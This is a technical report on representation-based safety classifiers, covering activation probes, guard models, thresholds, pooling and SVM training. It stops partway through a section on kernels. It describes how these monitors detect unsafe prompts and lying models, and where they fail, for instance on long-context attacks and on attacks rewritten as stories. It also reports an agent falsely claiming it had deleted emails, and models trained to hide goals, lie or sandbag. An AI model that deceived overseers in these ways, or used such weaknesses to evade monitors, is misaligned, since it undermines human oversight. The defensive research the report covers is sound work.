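# Classifiers on model representations for detecting unsafe outputs, and how their thresholds are set

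## What a representation-based safety classifier is

A representation-based safety classifier is a small statistical model that classifies text going into or coming out of a language model as safe or unsafe. Instead of the words themselves, it uses a *representation* of the text, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors, so a simple rule, often a flat surface that divides the vector space in two, can separate many unsafe texts from safe ones. Developers use these classifiers to block harmful requests, stop an answer partway through, or flag conversations for review.

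### From labelled examples to an action

People, or another model, first label examples as safe or unsafe. A neural network turns each example into a vector, and a training procedure fits a classifier to the labelled vectors. The classifier then gives each new vector a *decision score*, where a higher score means more suspicious. The operator picks a *threshold*, and the system flags any case that scores above it, which triggers an action such as a refusal.

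Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter of this kind for prompts, the messages that users send to a model. They gathered 30,568 harmful and harmless prompts. An off-the-shelf network with 33 million parameters converts each prompt into 384 numbers, written $x$. Logistic regression, one of the seven classifiers they tried, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

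$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The filter blocks the prompt if $p$ is 0.25 or more and otherwise passes it to the language model. The system took 37.6 milliseconds per prompt and blocked 95.9% of the harmful ones. Training determines the 384 weights and $b$, but Ahmed and colleagues chose the 0.25 threshold after looking at results on validation data. Another operator could choose a different threshold for the same classifier. A $p$ of 0.8 does not guarantee that 80% of prompts with that score are harmful. Making scores match actual frequencies takes a separate step called probability calibration.

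### Where the vector comes from

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which recomputes every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation* (many papers say "hidden state"). A thousand-token conversation in a model with thirty layers therefore produces thirty thousand activations, and a classifier that gives one verdict on the whole conversation has to condense them.

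A classifier trained on these activations is a *probe*. The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks without altering the networks, and compared the probes to thermometers. For language models the arithmetic hardly differs from the formula above. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens at one layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe applies the same weights to every token and averages:

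$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Other designs concatenate the activations of several layers, or produce a new score at each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, does both. Scoring each token lets a system interrupt a response while the model is still writing it.

The other source of vectors is a separate *embedding model*, a network built to turn a whole text into a single vector, called a *text embedding*. An embedding model has its own tokens, layers and activations. The one in *Reflex-Guard* averages its token vectors and scales the result to length one. Both sources give the classifier a vector computed from activations, but they differ in which model produces those activations.

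A classifier on text embeddings needs only the text, so it suits a company that uses a language model through a vendor's interface, or an auditor with old logs. The method can be very simple. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), logistic regression on vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3 model detected 97% of 1,930 unsafe Arabic prompts, and 97% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe.

Using a probe requires access to the monitored model's internal activations, so in practice only the developer or someone running a model with published weights can use one. The probe adds very little computation, because the model already computes its activations to produce text. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. A probe trained on one model does not work on another. Probes now run in commercial systems.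 Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a month of running a probe-based system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Guard models

The main alternative is a *guard model*, a full language model that reads the text and gives a verdict. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta established this design in *Llama Guard* (2023). They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on labelled prompts and responses, drawn from a set of 13,997, some of which they held back for testing. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the list, without retraining the model. A classifier on vectors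 takes no such list, so its policy depends entirely on the labels in its training data.

That flexibility takes a lot of computation. Current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to answer at a usable speed, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Ahmed and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 takes 255 milliseconds per request, nearly seven times as long as their own filter. Guards also normally work without the activations of the model they protect. All four guards that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares classify from raw text alone.

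The two families have begun to overlap. Llama Guard writes a verdict, but the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first token is also a score, so it too needs a threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaces the written verdict with a linear classifier that scores every token of the response, using the last-layer activations of a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. This classifier is mathematically a probe, but the guard is a second network that has to process the whole conversation, so it lacks the computational efficiency that makes ordinary probes attractive.

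### Counting the errors

In this report, unsafe cases are the *positive class*. A flagged unsafe case is a true positive, and a flagged safe case is a false positive. An unflagged unsafe case is a false negative, and an unflagged safe case is a true negative.

Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, worked with numbers small enough to count by hand. Xu gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model harmful prompts, each with a suffix optimised to make the model comply, and averaged the activations of the first eight tokens of each response. The detector scored a response by whether it lay closer to known refusals or to known cases of compliance. The test compared 226 refusals with 14 responses that complied. Xu reports an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both defined below) of 0.481, and only one set of counts fits those two figures:

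| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (complied) | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Safe (refused) | 27 | 199 | 226 |

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags, here 13 of 14, or 93%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 27 of 226, or 12%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 13 of 40, or about a third. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 14 of 240, or 5.8%. It depends on the data, not the classifier. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, whether from safe or unsafe cases, so recall and the false-positive rate either fall or stay the same. The *operating point* is the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

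One common measure involves no threshold. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Xu's 14 unsafe and 226 safe responses form 3,164 pairs, and the detector's AUROC of 0.960 means that it ranked about 3,037 of them correctly. So one detector has an AUROC of 0.960 and is wrong in two flags out of three. The figures do not conflict. AUROC compares cases one against one, whereas precision depends on how many safe cases there are, and here they outnumber the unsafe ones sixteen to one. (With 14 unsafe cases, a single response more or less moves recall by seven percentage points, so all of these figures are rough.)

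In real traffic the imbalance can be far worse. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses a day, of which 100 are unsafe, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector with Xu's recall and false-positive rate would catch 93 of the unsafe responses, but it would also flag about 11,900 of the 99,900 safe ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector could raise only 93 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of 0.09%.

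### What the label is about

All 240 responses in Xu's comparison responded to harmful prompts, but only 14 were harmful. A perfect prompt classifier would flag all 240 cases, while a perfect response classifier would flag only the 14 harmful responses. The choice between them depends on what the deployer wants the system to prevent.

Classifying the *prompt* lets the system act before the model has written anything, but it cannot show whether the model would have refused anyway. Much of the published evidence is about prompts, including the results from *Reflex-Guard*, the Arabic shared task and Google's work on Gemini. These results may not hold for responses, so the following sections specify whether each result is for prompts or responses.

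Classifying the *response* means judging what the model did. A harmless prompt can get a harmful response, as in Inan and colleagues' example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard classifies both prompts and responses with one model, using differently worded instructions for each. The streaming version of Alibaba's guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has two separate classification heads, one that judges the prompt and one that judges each token of the response as it appears.

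A response classifier can look better than it is, because harmful prompts and harmful responses tend to occur together. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this by predicting the safety labels of responses from embeddings of the prompts alone. The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 on two full datasets, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 when Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response. On these matched sets, logistic regression on the response texts reached 0.63 to 0.84. Responses therefore carry their own signal, but much of a high score on an unmatched dataset may come from the prompts. This is a particular concern for probes, because the activation at a response token also depends on the prompt.

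Sometimes a classifier needs both the prompt and the response to recognize unsafe output. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the response looked harmless without the request. They therefore classified the whole exchange, judging each part of the response in light of the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system, which had separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per query was less than half as high, but 2 vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The exchange classifier in this test was a fine-tuned language model, and it used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

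The fourth target is the model's own *behaviour*, for instance whether it is lying. A sentence such as "I have no hidden goal" contains nothing unsafe, and whether it is a lie depends on the model that produced it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to have it, so only that model was lying. The visible transcripts had the same structure, so the text did not reveal which model was lying. A probe on the activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995 and 94% recall at a 3% false-positive rate.

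Results like this one are recent and contested. A few months earlier, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the probabilities that models assign to their answers. The detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest cases left unflagged, with 0.5 as chance) was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie about a hidden belief or behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes work well on models trained to lie in this way. They used a much larger training set, of 163,016 transcripts, and a probe that reads many layers and tokens at once. Their probes also detected lies that well-known open-weight models tell about politically sensitive topics under pressure, which the researchers had not trained the models to tell. Detecting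 lies by highly capable misaligned models may matter most, but Cooney and colleagues point out that the field has no examples of such models, so a test can only estimate how well a detector would work on one.

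## The labelled examples and the vectors made from them

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it trains on, so its flags can be no more meaningful than the labels. Researchers can have experts or a language model judge each example, or they can give the same label to every response that a model produced under a certain condition.

### Who assigns the labels

Requests to attack a computer system and requests to defend one often use the same words. For their study of Gemini, Kramár and colleagues therefore had cybersecurity experts select and label short attack prompts, such as "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The small training set includes 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The study gives no separate count for the harmless lookalikes.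 Kramár and colleagues suspect that the experts' labelling mistakes explain some of their detectors' apparent failures.

Experts are also slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, then scored each one from 1 to 10 for both stakes and confidence. The researchers discarded every conversation with a stakes score between 4 and 7 or a confidence score below 8. They filtered their test data in the same way, so their results describe fairly clear cases, while a deployed detector would also have to classify unclear ones. When the researchers labelled samples by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's about as well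 as they matched each other's, and sometimes better. They concede that the probes may still have learned the particular way GPT-4o labels high stakes.

Labelling by condition requires no grading. Researchers instruct a model to lie, or train a hidden goal into it, and count the answers it then gives as lies. Answers from an honest condition form the negative class. The method takes little work and can label lies that a transcript does not reveal. But the two groups differ in the instruction or training as well as in the lying, and a probe may detect the wrong difference. Fomin, David and LeVi raise this problem in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* for probes meant to predict an agent's harmful actions. Such a probe may only reflect the prompt or the way the researchers constructed the contrast. The same problem may help explain why the detectors that Cooney and colleagues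 tested did well on models told to lie and poorly on models trained to lie.

A probe trained on a narrow label can still detect more than that label covers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes only on what they call contextual falsehoods, but the probes also detected introspective ones, in which a model misdescribes itself. The exception was a model trained to deliberately underperform at mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63.

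### Hard negatives and matched pairs

A *hard negative* is a safe example that closely resembles an unsafe one. Without hard negatives, a classifier trained on cyberattack prompts and ordinary chat could score well just by recognising that a prompt was about security. It would then flag harmless requests from students, auditors, and programmers fixing their own code. Kramár and colleagues' hard negatives include questions about past breaches (how attackers got into Equifax in 2017, for example), requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and queries from learners on security-training platforms. The researchers also generated conversations that develop the way a gradual attack does but never turn malicious.

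Hard negatives remained difficult even though the training data included them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts, 14.1% of the short hard negatives and 19.7% of the multi-turn ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 149 short prompts and 61 conversations; if so, a single conversation changes the multi-turn rates by 1.6 points. The same detector can therefore have a false-positive rate below 1% or above 10%, depending on which safe examples the test set includes.

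Responses need a different control, because the label can often be predicted from the prompt alone, as Kadadekar's experiments showed. The solution is to collect a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) built such a dataset in *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* A pool of four language models answered 47,799 prompts, and a fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged whether the answers respected safety, human values and cultural norms. For each prompt, the researchers aimed to keep one answer that met all three standards and one that broke at least one.

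The result warrants caution because the judge is smaller than any of the models it judged, and the paper gives two sizes for the dataset, 382,424 samples in its abstract and 24,499 in its list of contributions. Even with pairing, if one of the four models wrote most of the bad answers, a classifier could learn to recognise that model's style.

Single words can also reveal an example's label. McKenzie and colleagues found this problem in the first training data they generated with GPT-4o. To reduce it, they had GPT-4o describe a situation before writing the user's message, and they used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples whose label could be predicted from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Their finished probe still classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they deleted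 "emergency".

### Unsafe content and misaligned behaviour

The experts in the Gemini study could label a prompt by reading it. *Misaligned behaviour* is harder to label, because it depends on what the model did, knew or had agreed to do. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Its 477 tasks put an agent under pressure, such as an order from a person in authority, a limit on queries or a corrupted file. Each task has a matched version without the pressure. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It ran out of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

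The text of that report is harmless, and a reader can tell it is false only by checking the log of the agent's actions. The judge therefore compares the agent's statements with a time-ordered record of what the agent saw and did. It labels each run separately because an agent under pressure may still report honestly. It does not see the outcomes the task's designers expected.

The researchers then replayed Gemini's runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 falsified runs and 295 others. It caught 7 of the 37 at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and all 37 at a threshold that flagged 5%. Because the false-alarm rate is measured per turn and recall per run, more than 1% of honest runs could contain a false alarm at the 1% threshold.

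Other researchers use "misaligned" for harmful advice. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one field starts giving bad answers in others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice and tested it on questions about law and security. The original Qwen3-32B graded the answers on a five-level scale of harm, and the researchers counted the top two levels, "major" and "critical", as misaligned. In a check on 200 outputs, human grades fell within one level of the model's at least 90% of the time. This gives only limited support for the labels, because "moderate" and "major" are one level apart but only "major" counts as misaligned.

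Hu and colleagues used these labels to build a detector that predicts a misaligned answer before the model writes it. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, and one in this study is described as "Evasion of detection or controls". The researchers kept features that changed during the harmful fine-tuning and were linked to misaligned answers, then trained logistic regression on the strength of those features. They used 100 queries for training and 100 for testing, with half of each set leading to misaligned answers.

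| Features used | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 75% |
| 25 | 89% | 76% |
| 50 | 94% | 80% |

Guessing would get 50%, although the abstract calls this result "high accuracy". With only 100 test queries, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the rise from 75% to 80% may be chance. The gap between training and test accuracy grows from 7 points to 14, which suggests that the larger versions partly memorised their few training examples. The labels are also specific to one model, because a query that draws harmful advice from the fine-tuned model may get a sensible answer from the original. By contrast, an attack prompt in the Gemini study is an attack whichever model receives it.

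A single label for misalignment groups very different things together. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, divides misalignment into 18 *misalignment indicators*, which are fine-grained cognitive processes that accompany behaviours such as strategic deception, deliberate underperformance and self-preservation. Linear probes are trained to detect these indicators in a model's activations. An automated pipeline generated the multi-turn training conversations, while the test data came from behaviour that an automated system elicited from models, established benchmarks, and natural harmless conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, matching a strong language model used as a judge. The paper also reports a low false-positive rate on harmless traffic.

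In principle, a reviewer can also use indicators to see which process triggered a flag. But how well such a detector works depends on whether the generated conversations contain the real process or only an imitation of it, so the separate test material is important.

### Making the test unlike the training

Developers normally divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the classifier on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the threshold, and keep the test set for the final measurement. They usually shuffle the data and split it at random, so that the three parts resemble each other. Hu and colleagues drew their training and test queries from the same dataset.

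Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the training, validation and test sets differ, because a deployed detector will receive inputs that nobody collected in advance. For ordinary harmless traffic, they trained on prompts from one Google product and used prompts from another for the other two sets, with only non-coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in testing. Hard negatives and multi-turn attacks appeared in training and testing but not in validation. Very long prompts appeared only in the test set, as did *jailbreaks*, which are attacks reworded or extended to get past a model's defences.

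New test material can introduce new label errors. For one set of jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story. Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so another model checked that the response to the story was harmful. To prevent leakage, the researchers also removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained requests that matched short prompts in the training data. This left 436.

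### Layers, tokens and scale

Once the examples have labels, each needs a vector, and a probe's designer has to decide which of the many activations to use.

The first decision is which layer of the model to take the vectors from. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. McKenzie and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to search for the best of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. They divided the training data into five parts, trained on four and measured accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, which had come out best in an earlier run of the search. The search used only synthetic conversations, so layer 31 may not be the best for real ones. The Anthropic system that concatenates several layers avoids choosing one but has to process a longer vector.

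The next step is to choose which tokens to take activations from. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt, while one in the middle cannot reflect a harmful request that comes later. The tokens also have to suit the label. Xu needed tokens from the response to find out whether a model had complied. Hu and colleagues wanted a forecast, so they had to use activations from before the answer. Kramár and colleagues used every token of the prompt.

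The numbers in an activation can differ greatly in scale. If one coordinate ranges over hundreds and another over hundredths, a classifier that penalises large weights or compares distances will pay attention mostly to the first. *Standardising* puts them on a common scale. For coordinate $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the training set,

$$x'_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

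The developer computes $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ once, from the training data alone, and stores them with the classifier. Recomputing them on new traffic would change the score of a text that had not changed. For a linear classifier the step costs nothing at run time, because it folds into the weights:

$$w \cdot x' + b = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\,x_i + \left(b - \sum_i \frac{w_i \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

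The embedding model in *Reflex-Guard* scales each vector to length one. This divides every coordinate in a text's vector by the same number, so a coordinate that dominates before the scaling still dominates afterwards.

### Reducing many tokens to one score

A linear probe gives token $j$ the score $s_j = w \cdot x_j$, so a text of $n$ tokens has $n$ scores. *Pooling* reduces them to one. The table gives each pooling formula and its result for a text of ten tokens in which the fifth scores 6 and the other nine score −1, with a threshold of 0.

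| Pooling method | Score for the whole text | Ten-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | −1.0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j$ | −0.3 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | 6.0 |
| Exponential moving average | $\max_j E_j$, with $E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}$ and $E_0 = 0$ | 2.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | 1.3 |
| Attention weighting | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, with $a_j = e^{q \cdot x_j} / \sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}$ | 2.2 |

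The system passes the text if it uses the mean score, $(6 - 9)/10 = -0.3$, but flags it if it uses the maximum, which is 6. For a linear probe, the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean vector, so a developer can store only the mean vector for each text, although the maximum score cannot be recovered from it.

The other methods lie between these two. The exponential moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives half the weight to the current token and half to the running average. It is −0.94 after four tokens, rises to 2.53 at the fifth and is below zero again by the seventh. The rolling mean over $T = 3$ tokens reaches $(6 - 1 - 1)/3 \approx 1.33$. Both respond to a short harmful passage and partly smooth out a single stray token.

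Attention weighting uses a second learned vector, $q$, to set how much each token counts. If $q \cdot x_j$ is 2 for the fifth token and 0 for the rest, the fifth gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of any other token, which is 45% of the total weight. The score is then $0.45 \times 6 - 0.55 \approx 2.2$.

Adding harmless tokens, each at −1, widens the differences between the methods. The mean falls below zero once there are seven of them. The attention-weighted score stays positive for longer, but the harmless tokens also take a share of the total weight, and with 45 of them the score is negative. In a text of a million tokens, both scores are practically −1, while the maximum is still 6.

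A maximum goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose that each harmless token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of scoring above the threshold by accident, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm on a text of $n$ harmless tokens is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The exact figures are unreliable because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the risk still grows with length.

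Kramár and colleagues combined attention with a maximum. A small neural network first turns each activation $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. Several *heads*, each with its own learned vectors $q_h$ and $v_h$, then weight the tokens separately, and a standard attention probe adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{q_h \cdot y_k}}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

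Their *MultiMax* probe drops the weights and takes the highest value of $v_h \cdot y_j$ for each head. Their *rolling attention* probe keeps the weights but computes the average within a sliding window of $m$ tokens, ten by default, and takes the highest window. For one head, with $v_j = v \cdot y_j$,

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j}$$

The weights are relative to one another only within the window, so the example's score of 2.2 would stay the same however much harmless text surrounded the window.

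### The long-context test

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by padding short requests with public code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request was at the beginning, at the end or just before the last body of code. Except where noted in the table, the researchers had trained the probes and set their thresholds only on short prompts, using a threshold rule that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

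| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
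| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The long-attack percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the mean-pooled linear probe would have missed 229 and the selected rolling-attention probe 7. On short attacks they missed 13.69% and 8.58%, so testing only short prompts would have shown a modest difference between them and would not have revealed the mean-pooled probe's failure on long ones. The ordinary attention probe did nearly as badly as the mean-pooled probe on long attacks. Two of the maximum-based probes caught every long attack but flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, which would make them useless for a programmer who pastes in a large codebase.

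A higher threshold would reduce those false alarms but miss more attacks. The mean would probably work poorly at any threshold, since one request among hundreds of thousands of tokens barely changes an average.

The linear probes may have had a disadvantage unrelated to pooling, because their training settings were tuned for larger probes. Kramár and colleagues blame these settings for their linear probe's median AUROC of 0.81 on a separate collection of public datasets, against 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. Poor training cannot explain the long-context failure, though, because the same probe caught 86% of short attacks.

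Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations of so many long texts did not fit into the memory of Google's processors. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so a million tokens at one layer would take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With a better pooling method, training on short texts gave most of the same benefit. An automated search tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at maximum-based solutions. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The best design it found missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts.

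A probe's training starts from random weights, so chance affects such comparisons. The researchers trained each design from 100 different starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. In repeated resampling of those runs, the selected probe beat both linear probes every time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only about half the time. No design was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, while the linear probe with a moving average missed 14%. The moving-average probe missed fewer partly because it flags more inputs of every kind, including 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives. All of these results are for prompts, not for Gemini's responses.

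McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for their high-stakes label on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, and found that attention weighting, the mean and a "softmax" probe did better than probes based on the maximum. The softmax probe weights each token by its own score, in proportion to $e^{s_j/\phi}$, so a large $\phi$ gives nearly the mean and a small one nearly the maximum. The last-token probe did poorly throughout, even though its activation can draw on the entire text. They explain that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, so a method that keeps only the most alarming passage loses the context. The maximum-based probes nearly caught up on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words there determined how much was at stake. A maximum ought also to do best on a long block of code with one harmful request inside.

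## Training support vector machines and other classifiers

Once every example has a single vector, a training procedure can search for a rule that separates the unsafe vectors from the safe ones. The simplest rule uses the linear score from the start of this report, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The points where $f(x) = 0$ form a flat surface, with positive scores on one side and negative on the other. Many flat surfaces may separate the same training examples, and training methods differ in which one they choose. A *support vector machine* chooses the surface that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

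### The margin and the hinge loss

Give each unsafe example the label $y_i = +1$ and each safe one $y_i = -1$. The signed distance from a point $x$ to the surface is $f(x)/\lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ doubles every score but leaves the surface where it was, so the scale is a matter of convention. The usual convention makes the nearest unsafe example score exactly $+1$ and the nearest safe one exactly $-1$. Each then lies $1/\lVert w \rVert$ from the surface, and the gap between the classes, the *margin*, is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide. The widest margin therefore comes from the shortest $w$:

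$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

No solution exists if the classes overlap, as they do when a label is wrong or a safe prompt looks just like an attack. The standard machine therefore allows violations and charges for them through the *hinge loss*, $\max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))$. An unsafe example that scores 1.5 costs nothing. One that scores 0.4 is on the correct side but inside the margin, and costs 0.6. One that scores −2 costs 3. (The hinge loss also has a link to total variation, a measure of divergence that a later section covers.) Training minimises

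$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for margin violations. Raising it narrows the margin and makes the classifier tolerate fewer errors on the training examples. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out examples.

Setting the derivatives of this expression to zero shows which examples matter:

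$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i = 0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is $C$ times the steepness of the hinge loss at example $i$. The loss is flat for correctly classified examples outside the margin, so they have $\alpha_i = 0$ and drop out of the sum. Examples inside the margin or on the wrong side have $\alpha_i = C$. The loss has a corner at the margin's edge, so examples there can have any $\alpha_i$ from 0 to $C$. The examples with $\alpha_i$ above zero are the *support vectors*. They alone determine the decision surface, so deleting all the others and retraining would give the same classifier.

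Adding a thousand more harmless recipes to a safety classifier's training set will probably not move the decision surface, but adding a few hard negatives may. A wrong label can do real damage, because a mislabelled example usually ends up on the wrong side of the surface, where it has the maximum weight $C$.

### A worked example

Suppose each text has a vector of only two numbers. The unsafe examples are (3, 3), (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the safe ones are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Set $C = 1$.

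The closest pair from opposite classes is (3, 3) and (1, 1). The widest margin runs between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, so $w$ has the form $(a, a)$. The two points must score $+1$ and $-1$, which gives $6a + b = 1$ and $2a + b = -1$. Hence $a = 0.5$, $b = -2$ and

$$f(x) = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 2$$

The other four examples score 1.5 or −1.5. They lie outside the margin, so (3, 3) and (1, 1) are the only support vectors, each with $\alpha = 0.25$. As a check, $0.25 \times (3,3) - 0.25 \times (1,1) = (0.5, 0.5)$, which is $w$.

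A new text with the vector (3, 2) scores $1.5 + 1 - 2 = 0.5$, so a system with a threshold of 0 flags it. Since the score is below 1, the text lies inside the margin, closer to the surface than any training example. The score is the text's distance from the surface, 0.71, multiplied by $\lVert w \rVert$, which is also 0.71. It does not mean a 50% chance that the text is unsafe.

With $C = 0.1$, the optimum is $w = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and $b = -\tfrac43$. The margin widens from 2.83 to 4.24, the points (3, 3) and (1, 1) now lie inside it, and all six examples are support vectors. The surface stays in the same place because the six points are arranged symmetrically, but the new text's score falls from 0.5 to 0.33. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the text under only one of the two settings, so an operator who retrains with a different $C$ has to choose the threshold again.

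### Kernels and curved surfaces

Substituting the formula for $w$ into the score gives $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (x_i \cdot x) + b$. The training examples now appear only in dot products, which measure how similar two vectors are. A *kernel* is another measure of similarity, $k(x_i, x)$, that takes the place of the dot product. The most common choice is the *radial* kernel:

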